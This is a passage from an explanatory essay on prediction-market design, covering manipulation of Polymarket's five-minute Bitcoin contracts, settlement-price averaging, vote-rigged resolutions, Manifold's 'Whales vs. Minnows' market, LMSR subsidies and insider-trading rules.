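But the researchers chose these accounts because they had won in the flagged periods. Some were probably just lucky, and lucky winners would also be expected to do no better than average elsewhere. Removing the winners also makes the remaining traders look worse. Changing the thresholds varies the manipulators' total from $4.1 million to $10 million, but it doesn't solve this problem. Some of the 821 may also have been fast traders who saw Bitcoin jump and bought the winning side before Polymarket's price caught up.

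The $8.2 million also leaves out fees and any losses on the Bitcoin trades. It averages $5,096 per flagged period, or 0.3 percent of a $1.7 million burst, so a round-trip cost of 0.3 percent would have wiped out the profit. Casual traders would still have lost just as much, but the money would have gone to other people in the Bitcoin market.

The market makers' results are harder to explain by selection. They earned an average of $215 in ordinary periods and lost $381 in flagged ones. This supports the idea that somebody was taking advantage of them, but it is hard to reconcile with the model, in which market makers are the main winners. They may have made up the loss through slightly unfair prices in other periods, but the $3.1 million they earned in those periods also includes the ordinary gap between buying and selling prices, and the data don't separate the two.

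### Could the bursts be hedging?

Market makers who have sold Up contracts lose money if Bitcoin rises, so they might buy Bitcoin as insurance. Their buying could push the price over the strike without anyone meaning to manipulate it.

Hedging by market makers is very unlikely to explain the bursts, because they had too little at risk. In periods with an upward burst, all the market makers together were short only about 1,350 Up contracts when the last ten seconds began, so they could lose at most about $1,350. A hedge should roughly match the risk it covers, and nobody would buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin to insure against a loss that small. The 821 accounts' position was also tiny compared with the burst, but that is consistent with an attempt to push the price, since the purchase would have to be large enough to move Bitcoin regardless of the size of their position.

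The timing also doesn't fit hedging by market makers. Their positions built up steadily over the five minutes, but net Bitcoin buying was close to zero for the first 215 seconds and came almost entirely in the last ten seconds. Dai and colleagues add that a contract at 95 cents hardly responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so market makers had little to hedge in the cases where bursts overturned near-certain results. These arguments rule out hedging by Polymarket's market makers as the main cause, but not large Bitcoin orders placed for reasons unconnected with Polymarket.

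### Averaging the settlement price

The first version of the paper appeared on June 30, 2026, and Polymarket announced a new settlement rule a month later. From August 7, the five-minute contract settled on Bitcoin's average price over the last 30 seconds, and from August 14, over the last 60 seconds. The strike also became an average.

Suppose Bitcoin's price is P and a push raises it by d for the last ten seconds. The 60-second average is then

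[50P + 10(P + d)] / 60 = P + d/6.

A ten-second push now moves the settlement price by one-sixth as much as before. To raise the settlement price by 0.03 percent, a manipulator has to raise Bitcoin by 0.18 percent for ten seconds, or by 0.03 percent for a full minute while other traders sell to them. Five-sixths of the average is also fixed with ten seconds left, so the share of contracts with near-even odds at that point fell from 4 percent to 0.4 percent.

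| | Feb 12–Apr 8 | May 20–Aug 6 | Aug 14–Oct 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single reading | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Extra order flow in last ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Extra price movement in last ten seconds | 15% | 7% | None |
| Favourites at 90 cents or more that lost when a burst opposed them | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |

For the last column, Dai and colleagues identified favourites 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging starts. Its 2.5 percent is close to the 2.0 percent for ordinary periods. Late trading was also no longer concentrated in near-even contracts, and they found little sign that manipulators had spread their pushes over the full minute.

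Bursts as large as the flagged ones still occurred in 6.2 percent of periods under the 60-second average, down from 10.3 percent in the 79 days before the switch. If the remaining bursts had nothing to do with Polymarket, the same may be true of more than half of those flagged earlier.

The researchers also followed 921 accounts that met their definition of a manipulator between May and August. These accounts made $7.4 million in flagged periods before the switch and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards, when only 323 of them were still trading. Accounts that had only been lucky would have stopped winning too, so the fall in profits is weaker evidence than the change in results. Press coverage in July may also have scared some manipulators off, but fear of getting caught wouldn't explain why the remaining bursts no longer changed who won. In November, Polymarket (2026) still listed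 Chainlink's averaged prices among its data feeds for developers.

The paper also proposes longer contracts as a remedy. With more time, Bitcoin's price usually moves too far from the strike for a push to change the result. In the model's example, the chance that a push can change the result is 50 percent when one ordinary Bitcoin order comes before it, 46 percent with two and 34 percent with three. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled in the same way, seemed to confirm this. Before the five-minute contract existed, late order flow rose by only about 7 percent when a fifteen-minute contract was settling, and there was no sign of an extra reversal.

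Results in the paper's appendix make longer contracts look less reliable. After the five-minute contract launched, fifteen-minute contracts that were near-even at the end attracted about three times the late order flow of those that weren't, and more of the price move reversed. The estimate is based on fewer than 150 contracts, but it suggests that people who had learned to move the results of five-minute contracts did the same to longer ones when the result was close. Lengthening a contract only makes close finishes rarer, while averaging also makes them harder to move.

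Other exchanges face the same choice. Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026. CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, settles its hourly event contracts on an average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index settle at the price set in the closing auction, which combines many traders' orders.

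### Results that a few people decide

Moving Bitcoin's price takes a lot of money, but some other contracts depend on a source that one person can change. In November 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Around the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance at the location that mattered for the bet, and by the next morning the change was gone. The institute said the edit was unauthorized. A rule requiring the map to show the advance for several days would have stopped a one-night edit from counting, much as averaging stops a ten-second push in Bitcoin's price from determining the result.

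Waiting doesn't help if the people who decide the result have bets on it. Chakraborty and Das modelled this in *Trading On A Rigged Game* with two people, Alice and Bob, who each have some private evidence about the truth. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. Then both vote, and the contract pays $1 if both vote Yes, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both vote No. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes honestly. They trade with an automated market maker, which in one version pays traders according to how much they reduce the squared gap between the price and the payout.

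Suppose the price starts at 50 cents, and Alice raises it to 75 and plans to vote Yes. Bob can raise it to $1 and vote Yes too, which earns him 0.25², or about 6 cents. If he instead moves the price back to 50 cents and votes No, the payout is 50 cents and he also earns 0.25², so he gains nothing by voting against her. If they cooperate, Alice earns 0.5² − 0.25², or about 19 cents. If she had raised the price to 90 cents, Bob would have earned 1 cent by voting Yes and 16 cents by voting No.

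The final price then predicts the payout perfectly, but it doesn't reflect Bob's evidence and reflects at most a little of Alice's. The market maker pays for both traders' profits. Alice forecasts honestly only if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market and vote honestly. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, that chance has to be above 95 percent. Two voters controlling the whole result is an extreme case. When Chakraborty and Das add honest voters who don't trade, prices reflect more of what the traders know.

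Polymarket's disputes can raise the same problem, because the holders of UMA's tokens who vote on them can also bet. In March 2025, such a vote settled a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US before April. The result was Yes, although the two countries didn't sign a deal until the end of April. According to press reports, one holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts, and traders accused the holder of rigging the result. Polymarket said the outcome contradicted its guidance on the contract but refused refunds. It could forbid token holders from voting on contracts they have bet on, but it would struggle to enforce the rule while people can bet and vote under different pseudonyms.

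## Whales vs. Minnows: a market about its own traders

Even when UMA's voters wrongly settle a question about Ukraine, the question concerns events outside the market. In April 2023 Isaac King, a prominent user of the play-money exchange Manifold, opened a market that was only about its own traders. "Whales vs. Minnows" would resolve Yes if traders held at least 10,000 times as many Yes shares as there were traders holding No shares. King bet heavily on Yes and lost a large fortune in mana, Manifold's play money, along with about $30,000.

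Manifold's users had always made joke markets. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described some of them in a May 2023 column reproduced on the archive page *Manifold*. One was about whether at least 100 people would bet on it, and another was about whether its own probability would end in an even number. Whales vs. Minnows became one of the site's busiest markets, with 1,366 traders and 6.3 million mana of trading, or about $63,000 at the 2023 price of mana. That was more than the 4.8 million mana traded on Manifold's market on which party would win the 2024 presidential election.

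### Shares against heads

To win, the whales had to hold 10,000 Yes shares between them for every person who held No. One rich account could buy as many of these as it could afford. A No holder counted only once, whether they held one share or a million, so the minnows needed more people.

At a price of 50 percent, 10,000 Yes shares cost about 5,000 mana, or $50. The whales therefore had to spend another $50 for each new holder of a single No share, and 600 recruits could cancel out $30,000 of buying. The whales could also try to persuade No holders to sell.

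According to Alexander, the minnows cheated first. They asked friends to open accounts and join the market, then began paying people real money to do it. King, who made up most of the whales' side, responded by finding ways to cheat too.

A recruit with one No share could win at most one mana. The people with a reason to pay recruits were those with large No positions, so the minnows' side probably included some whales.

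The stakes could escalate quickly. Suppose a whale holds 1 million Yes shares, just enough to win against 100 No holders. If one more No holder joins, all of those shares will be worthless unless the whale buys another 10,000, for at most 10,000 mana. That purchase makes sense if it has even a 1 percent chance of ending the contest. But someone with a large No position can reason the same way about paying for the next recruit. Each step looks small compared with what the two sides have already staked, and neither has an obvious place to stop.

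Other users then bet on the contest. Hays opened a mirror-image market on whether shares of No would outnumber holders of Yes by 10,000 to one, and 43 people traded in it. Imuli opened a market on whether the drama would make anyone quit Manifold for at least a week, and its price ended at 2 percent. On a site for funding charitable projects, King later claimed "first place on the inverse Manifold profit leaderboard".

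### Effort without a forecast

Whales vs. Minnows had a very good Brier score of about 0.006, since the price ended at 8 percent and the minnows won. But nobody outside the market had any use for the forecast. It could only improve decisions about how to trade in that same market, and there would have been nothing to predict if King had never opened it.

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract measured Bitcoin's price, which existed independently of the contract, and traders who pushed the price distorted that measurement. In Whales vs. Minnows, the outcome depended on the trading itself. A large Yes purchase raised the price and also made Yes more likely, so the price mostly reflected which side had more money and friends left to bring in.

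King lost money about as freely as any trader in Hanson and Oprea's model, and the money did attract a great deal of effort. But people put that effort into recruiting and looking for loopholes, because that was how to win. Bad bettors' losses pay for forecasting only when forecasting is how others win that money.

Some people are good both at winning markets like this one and at forecasting. According to a frequent Manifold user who defended the site in an online debate, Manifold's top trader at the time made half of their total profit from Whales vs. Minnows, and still ranked third once Manifold stopped counting profits from such markets. But the market's biggest winner later lost all of those winnings on bad predictions. Two people are a small sample, but the second case shows why the source of a trader's mana matters. Until the winner lost it, mana won by outmanoeuvring King could move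 prices on serious questions.

Markets can also refer to themselves by paying out according to their own final price. People have tried this for questions that are subjective or too expensive to answer. If such a contract trades at 50 and everyone expects others to push it to 90, buying is profitable whatever the true answer is. Manifold's topic page *Self-resolving* compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by choosing the faces the other judges will choose.

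The page recommends settling on a poll instead, or deciding at random whether to find out the real answer and cancelling all trades if not. With cancellation, nobody gains by pushing the price, because either the truth decides the payout or everyone gets their mana back. But cancellation also reduces the reward for research. Someone who knows that 100 shares priced at 50 mana in total are worth 70 would normally expect to make 20 mana. With a 10 percent chance of a real answer, the expected profit falls to 2 mana.

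### Did Manifold reward good forecasters?

In theory, a play-money exchange becomes more accurate over time because good forecasters get richer and gain more influence on prices. Robin (2024) argued in *Manifold markets isn't very good* that Manifold had too many other ways to get rich. Users could earn mana by winning contests like King's, which users called "whalebait", or by doing tasks they had set for themselves and bet on. They could also borrow mana, lose it and start again with a new account.

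Creators could also earn mana by asking popular questions. A user's post titled *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* recalls that they once received 10 mana for each trader on a question that cost them 100, so ten traders repaid the cost. The bonus later fell to 5 mana, so repaying the cost took twenty traders. Because the bonus depended on the number of traders, a joke could earn it as easily as a question whose answer somebody needed.

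Robin also complained that in a few long-term markets, often on whether AI will cause human extinction, a small number of rich users had held the price where they wanted it. Other traders have little incentive to correct such a price, since nobody could collect a payout for having predicted extinction.

As evidence that accuracy suffered, Robin cited average Brier scores of 0.168 for Manifold and 0.111 for the forecasting site Metaculus. James Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, replied that the two sites ask different questions. Manifold's users had created more than 130,000 markets of varying seriousness, and personal questions tend to score worse than, say, scientific ones. He also said that Manifold generally did better than Kalshi and Polymarket on a website that compares calibration. Robin had also pointed to Manifold's poor result in a recent Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest.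 Grugett said the result worried him, but added that Manifold had beaten 99.5 percent of entrants the year before.

Grugett was right that the raw scores weren't comparable, but Metaculus still scored better on questions that appeared on both sites. The *Manifold* archive page quotes an analysis by Nikos Bosse of 64 such questions, in which Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107. Metaculus was ahead on 48 of them. However, Metaculus had more forecasters, and some of the Manifold markets may have had very few traders, so the result doesn't show that Manifold's rewards caused the difference.

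Grugett also argued that traders can profit by correcting any bias in a market. Whether they do depends on how much they can gain, and in the random-trade experiment a few cents wasn't enough to get them to remove most of the error.

By the time of this exchange, Manifold had changed many of the rules. It had cut the bonuses and made question creators pay for their own market makers. It had also stopped lending mana, so accounts could no longer go into debt, hidden whalebait markets, and left them out of its rankings. The Manifold user thought only about one and a half of Robin's six complaints about easy mana still applied. Robin answered that people who had got rich under the old rules kept their mana, and that new trading fees meant small errors weren't worth correcting. The user put the fee at about 3.5 percent for a trade at even odds, which could leave a price wrong by up to 1.8 percentage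 points.

### Betting on other people's goals

Grugett's remark about personal questions has since been properly tested. Many Manifold users open markets on their own goals, such as whether they will go to the gym three times this week or finish a thesis draft by Friday. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared 6,150 of these markets, opened by 1,660 people, with a sample of markets on outside events such as elections and sports.

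| | Own goals and plans | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 6,150 | 6,272 |
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Share settled as Yes | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Estimated share settled as Yes when priced at 50% | 39% | 47% |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |

On average, final prices were 4.4 percentage points too high in personal markets and 0.9 points too high in markets on outside events. In personal markets that ended between 20 and 80 percent, they were 9.4 points too high. Some of the gap between the two kinds of market arises because they differ in size, length and price. With those held equal, the overestimate was still about 2 points larger in personal markets, even when the same user had created both kinds.

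The subject of a personal market could have corrected these prices more easily than anyone. Someone who sees their gym market at 60 percent can buy No and stay at home, or buy Yes and go. On Manifold, that person usually also declares the result. But other users typically spent only about 383 mana on a personal market, a few dollars at most, which gave the subject little reason to skip the gym or abandon a thesis.

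The optimism came from the other traders. Nearly all the markets opened at 50 percent, and in the first day these traders lowered prices in markets on outside events by an average of 4.5 points, which was sensible because most such events don't happen. For people's goals, they lowered prices by only 0.8 points. In markets on things the creator wouldn't want, such as relapsing or falling ill, they lowered prices by 6.4 points, and those markets ended up with almost no bias. Traders may have been rooting for the person, or they may have had only the stated goal to go on, and the data fit both explanations.

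Chen and colleagues found that the creators' own trades accounted for 38 percent of the eventual movement towards the right answer in personal markets, compared with 9 percent in markets on outside events. Almost half of the creators' contribution came on the last day, too late to be much use as a forecast. The researchers couldn't determine whether the creators were trading on what they knew, deciding the result to suit their bets, or both.

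Creators do not seem to have profited much at other traders' expense. Their purchases in personal markets were on the winning side 4 percentage points more often than strangers' purchases in the same market. But they bought late, when the price already reflected much of what they knew, and their profit per share was not measurably higher than strangers'.

Kalshi's markets on single people and companies overpriced Yes by about as much. The stakes there are much larger, so people who are the subject of the bets, like Santos, are more tempted to change their plans to win. The Manifold figures come from play money and can't show how often people would do that for thousands of dollars.

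Correcting the bias would barely improve accuracy. Only about 0.003 of the 0.056 difference in Brier scores comes from miscalibration. Most of the rest comes from traders being worse at telling which people would succeed. When Chen and colleagues used older markets to adjust the prices of newer ones, the Brier score improved by 1.5 percent, which could be due to chance.

Unlike King's, these markets do reward forecasting, but one person has most of the useful knowledge. Traders who had dealt with that person before on Manifold picked the winning side no more often than strangers did. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking people to report their progress or state their own probability might improve the forecasts more than adding traders would.

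## Subsidised markets: paying for a forecast without relying on losing bettors

On most prediction markets, people who forecast well earn what other traders lose. This doesn't work when one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they don't. Nobody will bet against that person, so the price never reflects what they know. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes that whoever wants the forecast should pay for it. This sponsor funds an automated market maker, a program like the one Manifold uses, which loses money to people who improve its price.

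### How the sponsor pays

Hanson's program uses a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Suppose an event has n possible outcomes, and the program has sold qᵢ contracts that pay $1 if outcome i happens. Define

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b),

where the sum covers all the outcomes and b is a dollar amount chosen by the sponsor. A trader who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a contract on outcome i is the rate at which C rises with qᵢ:

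pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b).

The prices always add up to $1. With two outcomes and no trades yet, both are 50 cents.

Suppose b is $100 and a trader thinks the event is 70 percent likely. Buying 84.73 Yes contracts raises the price from 50 to 70 cents and costs $51.08, or about 60 cents each. If the event happens, the trader collects $84.73 and makes $33.65. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $51.08. When 70 percent is the true chance, the average profit is

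0.7 × $33.65 − 0.3 × $51.08 = $8.23,

and the sponsor pays it. If the original 50 percent was right, the trader loses $8.72 on average, which goes to the sponsor.

These payoffs are b × ln(0.7/0.5) and b × ln(0.3/0.5). In general, a trader receives b times the natural logarithm of the new price divided by the old price, using the prices of the outcome that happens. Moving the price from 50 to 60 and then to 70 pays the same as moving it in one step, and moving it up and back down pays nothing. This subsidy therefore gives nobody a reason to trade for the sake of trading, whereas Manifold's old bonuses rewarded people for attracting traders to a question.

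If a second trader raises the price from 70 to 90 cents and the event happens, the sponsor pays $33.65 to the first trader and $25.13 to the second. The total, $58.78, is what a single trader would have earned by raising the price from 50 to 90 cents. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) showed that the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between.

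The sponsor also knows the largest possible loss in advance. Before any trades, each of the n terms in the sum is 1, so C starts at b ln n. Traders have therefore paid C(q) − b ln n in total, and if outcome i happens, the program owes them qᵢ. The loss is

qᵢ − C(q) + b ln n.

C(q) is never less than qᵢ, because exp(qᵢ/b) is one of the positive terms in the sum. The sponsor's loss therefore can't exceed b ln n, which is $69.31 when b is $100 and there are two outcomes. The sponsor loses the full amount only if traders become certain of the result and are right. Hanson advises sponsors to start the price at their own best estimate, since otherwise they will pay the first trader for information they already have.

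### How much to offer

The forum post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats the subsidy parameter b as a measure of how much an answer is worth to the sponsor. Suppose $50 of research would show that an event priced at 50 percent is really either 30 or 70 percent likely. When b is $100, the researcher can expect to earn only $8.23, so nobody does the research. It becomes worthwhile when b reaches about $608. The sponsor could then lose as much as $421 but would expect to pay about $50, which covers the research that noise traders paid for in the earlier example based on Kyle's model.

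A larger b makes the price more expensive to move. Moving a correct price from 50 to 70 cents costs a manipulator $8.72 on average when b is $100 and $87 when b is $1,000. Whoever moves it back can expect to earn the same amount, at the manipulator's expense.

A large b also makes honest corrections expensive. When b is $1,000, a trader needs $511 to move the price from 50 to 70 cents. If the people who know the answer have only $100 each, the price may stay too close to where it started.

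### A randomised comparison with an order book

In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) tested the design in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 664 forecasters to a market with an ordinary order book and 679 to an LMSR market. Both groups bet play money on the same 147 questions, mostly about world events.

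The LMSR market had an average Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.245 for the order book. The 14 percent difference was statistically significant (p = 0.024). The researchers averaged each question's score over every day it was open, so the difference also reflects how early the forecasts were right. The tournament's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so these numbers aren't comparable with most of the earlier ones.

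The subsidised market did better without attracting more activity. A typical question had 74 traders in the LMSR market and 80 in the order book, with about 300 orders in each. The order book did worst on questions with few traders and early in a question's life, but by the end the two markets performed almost equally well. This matches Hanson's theory that an order book is least useful when there is hardly anyone to trade with. However, traders chose their own questions, and the link between the number of traders and the order book's performance was weak (a correlation of 0.17).

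In the next season, Atanasov and colleagues compared LMSR markets with team polls, in which members discussed the questions and each stated a probability. An algorithm combined the probabilities, giving more weight to people with good records. The elite forecasters had finished in the top 2 percent of their group in an earlier season.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
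| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Choosing better forecasters improved the score by about 21 percent, even though the elite groups were less than a third as large. The difference between markets and polls was not significant, and that comparison is less reliable than the one between the two kinds of market because many of the elite forecasters chose which system to join.

The elite market's prices were also too close to 50 percent. Moving them further away with a formula fitted to the previous season improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156. The value of b may have been too high for the traders' budgets, since each trader began with 10,000 play dollars and moving a new question from 50 to 60 percent cost about 5,500.

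Sponsors can therefore get about the same accuracy without a market. They can also find good forecasters using either polls or markets, although luck matters more in markets. The correlation between ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can decide someone's rank.

Newer comparisons also have no consistent winner. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, the median forecast of a small panel of elite forecasters was more accurate than market prices (0.074 against 0.097, where lower is better). On a harder set from heavily traded markets, prices were more accurate than the paper's AI forecaster, though AI systems have improved considerably since then. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a finding by Diercks and colleagues that Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation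 and GDP were at least as accurate as those of professional forecasters. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a subsidy.

### Why unsubsidised markets leave gaps

In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Whitaker and Mazlish argue that markets on most useful questions will need subsidies. They divide traders in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who trade to profit from better analysis. Savers buy shares and bonds because they can expect their money to grow, which prediction markets can't offer. Gamblers want quick results on events they already follow. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £227,421 bet on a minor tennis match in progress but only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer. Without savers or gamblers, sharps can trade only with each other, and Milgrom and Stokey's theorem explains why they would be reluctant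 to.

Kalshi and Polymarket handled more than $44 billion of trading in 2025, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). That volume counts against the forecast by Whitaker and Mazlish, who didn't expect prediction markets to expand dramatically even if every legal barrier disappeared. But much of the money came from the gamblers they described, who can now place fast bets on sports and Bitcoin.

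Their argument holds up better for questions that gamblers find dull. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kalshi ran weekly markets on case numbers and vaccinations, which Asterisk reports averaged just $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one gave Germany a 3 percent chance of exceeding 35,000 cases, which it then did. No hospital system or public health agency seems to have used the forecasts. Asterisk also found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days. Impatient gamblers avoid these markets, so a subsidy might do the most good there, though the finding is only a correlation.

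Hanson agrees that somebody has to pay but doesn't regard that as a failure. In his blog post *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, he describes a market as an "information prize", an offer to pay whoever finds the answer. Noise traders happen to fund the prize at no cost to the people who want the information. The economist Casey Mulligan had argued that a prediction market needs to entertain people or serve some other purpose besides forecasting. Hanson replies that a market can exist solely to forecast, with traders who care only about money, if someone who wants the information subsidises it.

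The sponsor also has to offer enough money to attract informed traders. Before the invasion of Iraq, markets gave high odds that weapons of mass destruction would be found there. The economists Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz said these markets had no information to combine. Hanson answered that some people had direct knowledge, but the markets offered them too little to trade on it. A reader of the post pointed out that a sponsor may be unable to tell how much is enough, because an underfunded market can seem to work well.

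If the only traders in a subsidised market are people who know something, their profit comes from a sponsor who wanted the information, so no casual trader has to lose. Casual traders can still join and lose money by moving the price the wrong way, but the market doesn't depend on them.

### Who would pay for a public forecast

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and an investor in Polymarket, divided the people who might pay for prediction markets into naive traders, information buyers and hedgers. Most of the money now comes from the losses of casual and heavy bettors. Buterin saw nothing immoral in profiting from bad opinions, but The Block quotes him as calling it "fundamentally 'cursed'" to rely heavily on people who hold them, because this rewards exchanges for encouraging uninformed trading.

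Whoever buys a forecast pays for information that others can use for free. If a forecast costs $20,000 and 500 companies would each gain $100 from it, the companies would gain $50,000 in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. The market price is hard to keep secret because traders need to see it, and anyone who sees it can pass it on.

A company can avoid this problem by running a market for its own staff, but then it may have to worry about secrecy. Atanasov and colleagues quote Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying that the company's most useful questions were too sensitive for one of its internal markets. Anyone who looked at the prices would have become an insider under US securities rules.

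Whitaker and Mazlish also think a subsidy is an expensive way to buy a forecast, because it has to pay a crowd when the sponsor could hire a single team. This is only partly right for an LMSR market, where the sponsor's cost doesn't grow with the number of traders. But if ten people do the same research, the first to trade earns most of the reward, so people who expect competition will want a bigger reward before they start. A hired team can also explain its reasoning, while a market provides only a price. A little more accuracy is often worth nothing, since few decisions change when a forecast moves from 60 to 63 percent.

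Governments are the most plausible sponsors of public forecasts, because they can pay for things that benefit everyone. IARPA has funded several projects. One, DAGGRE, ran from 2011 to 2013, with about 300 users a month and around 100 questions about foreign events open at a time. According to Hanson's slides *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, it paid users $3,000 a month, with no reward for performance. In the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, anyone who made 25 forecasts received a $250 gift certificate. If all 679 people in the LMSR market had qualified, those payments would have come to about $170,000, or $1,150 a question.

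Whitaker and Mazlish accept that a government might reasonably subsidise a market on total national spending, which could guide interest rates, but they think governments would often prefer to keep geopolitical forecasts private. An article in Asterisk argues that demand may be a bigger obstacle than money, because Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over a decade and institutions have made little use of them. Its writer, who runs an AI forecasting company, expects people to prefer asking a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions.

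Buterin hopes that hedgers will replace the naive traders. Suppose a tariff has a 30 percent chance of taking effect and would cost an importer $100,000. The importer buys 100,000 Yes contracts at 32 cents each and loses $2,000 on average, but the contracts cover the loss if the tariff takes effect. *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets* (Capozzalo and Omelchenko, 2026) reports that Buterin wants to extend this to households. Each person would hold a basket of contracts that matches their future expenses, chosen by an AI model based on their spending records.

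Hedgers would get protection for their money, and their losses could pay for research as well as gamblers' losses do. But the importer has to lock up $32,000, and Buterin himself has complained that most exchanges pay no interest on such deposits. Whitaker and Mazlish also doubt that there is much demand, because banks already sell products that protect against changes in interest rates, prices and exchange rates. People mostly want insurance against the financial effects of an event, and an event contract covers these only roughly. Hedgers might fund good forecasts of tariffs, but they are unlikely to fund forecasts of a distant scientific result that affects nobody's budget.

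### Earning more by waiting or bluffing

Under Hanson's rule, a trader who trades only once does best by moving the price to their honest estimate. Hanson acknowledged in a note to his 2003 paper that this result ignores people who trade again later. They may earn more by hiding what they know.

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and a contract pays $1 if both land heads. The price starts at the correct 25 cents, and b is $100. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice immediately moves the price to her honest estimate (50 percent after heads, zero after tails), she earns an average of $21.58. Bob can then work out whether both coins landed heads and take the remaining profit.

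If Alice waits and Bob infers nothing from this, he moves the price to his own estimate. When his coin lands heads, that estimate is 50 cents. Alice then knows the answer and makes $69.31 by moving the price to $1 or zero. When his coin lands tails, which happens half the time, she earns nothing, so her average is $34.66. The sponsor still gets the right answer, but later.

Waiting is profitable with the two coins because they are much more informative together than separately. It isn't profitable when people's evidence overlaps. If Alice and Bob each test a product for the same fault, and each test is right 80 percent of the time, the first to report earns an average of $19.27 and the second $12.65. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov, Hanson and colleagues, 2009) proved that everyone reports honestly and immediately when signals are related only through the outcome, as these tests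 are. When signals are independent, like the coins or people's votes in an election, immediate honesty is no longer an equilibrium. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen) later showed that traders then "race to delay", each waiting until those who finish before them have made their last trade.

A trader can also bluff by moving the price the wrong way, hoping that others will follow. Suppose Alice knows that an event priced at 50 cents is 70 percent likely. If she traded honestly and raised the price to 70, she would make $8.23 on average. Instead she pushes it down to 30. Bob takes the drop as bad news and lowers the price to 20, and Alice then raises it to 70. On average, she loses $25.66 on her first trade and makes $58.27 on her second, for a profit of $32.61. Bob loses $24.38, which accounts for all of her extra profit. The sponsor still pays only $8.23,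 but sees a false price until Alice's second trade. If Bob had moved the price back to 50 instead, Alice would have lost $17.43 overall, even after raising it to 70.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proposed reducing the rewards for later trades. In the coin example, Alice would stop waiting if her second trade paid less than about 62 percent of the normal amount. They proved that with such a discount, the price approaches what it would be if everyone shared their information. But the discount also reduces the reward for reporting news that arrives late, so it suits questions where people already have their evidence when the market opens.

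It isn't clear how often people would use these strategies. Jian and Sami (2012) tested the theory in a laboratory in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. According to Gao and colleagues, participants behaved as predicted when everyone knew the order of trading in advance. Real markets rarely have a fixed order, and a trader who waits to trade last may lose the profit to someone else.

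Prices can also fail to combine information when nobody is gaming them. In Galanis's experiment, three AI agents traded in LMSR markets where their private signals together revealed the answer. With models tested in January 2026, the median final probability on the right answer was nearly 100 percent for the two easier kinds of problem, 73 percent for a harder kind and 50 percent for the hardest, which required each agent to work out what the others had inferred from one another's trades. Stronger models tested in April did better on every kind except the hardest. Telling the agents to maximise their profits over the whole market made no significant difference to accuracy.

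A subsidy doesn't prevent outcome manipulation either. If a company sponsors a market on whether a project will finish on time, an employee who can delay the project can bet on a delay and collect the sponsor's money. On an ordinary exchange, other traders might refuse to bet against that employee, but Hanson's program trades with anyone.

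## Which trades should be banned? The Macey–Enriques proposal and US rules

A company worried about that employee can ban the employee from betting or stop running markets on things one employee can delay. Macey and Enriques mostly favour the second remedy for public exchanges. In August 2026 they proposed letting people trade on what they know, unless doing so breaks a duty to somebody, and barring exchanges from listing contracts that tempt people to change the result.

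### Why stock-market rules may not fit

Macey and Enriques start from the different purposes of securities markets and prediction markets. Companies raise money by selling shares and bonds, and 58 percent of American households own shares. Prediction markets move money between bettors without financing anything, and the only thing they produce for anyone else is a forecast. Macey and Enriques put the value of all outstanding contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchanges at less than $500 million, compared with about $60 trillion for US shares.

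Insider trading in shares can do four kinds of harm. It uses up information that a company paid to gather, which gives companies less reason to gather it. It can reveal a company's plans, as when insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur bought shares after an ore discovery, before the company had finished buying the land. It lets managers profit from bad news and tempts them to delay announcements. Finally, market makers who lose to insiders widen their quotes, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise money.

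Macey and Enriques think the first three harms arise only with event contracts about companies, which are a small share of the total. Prediction markets can also have wider bid-ask spreads, but these only make betting less entertaining and don't make it harder for a company to build a factory. This argument dismisses the second harm too quickly, because a bet on a raid can also reveal the plan for it.

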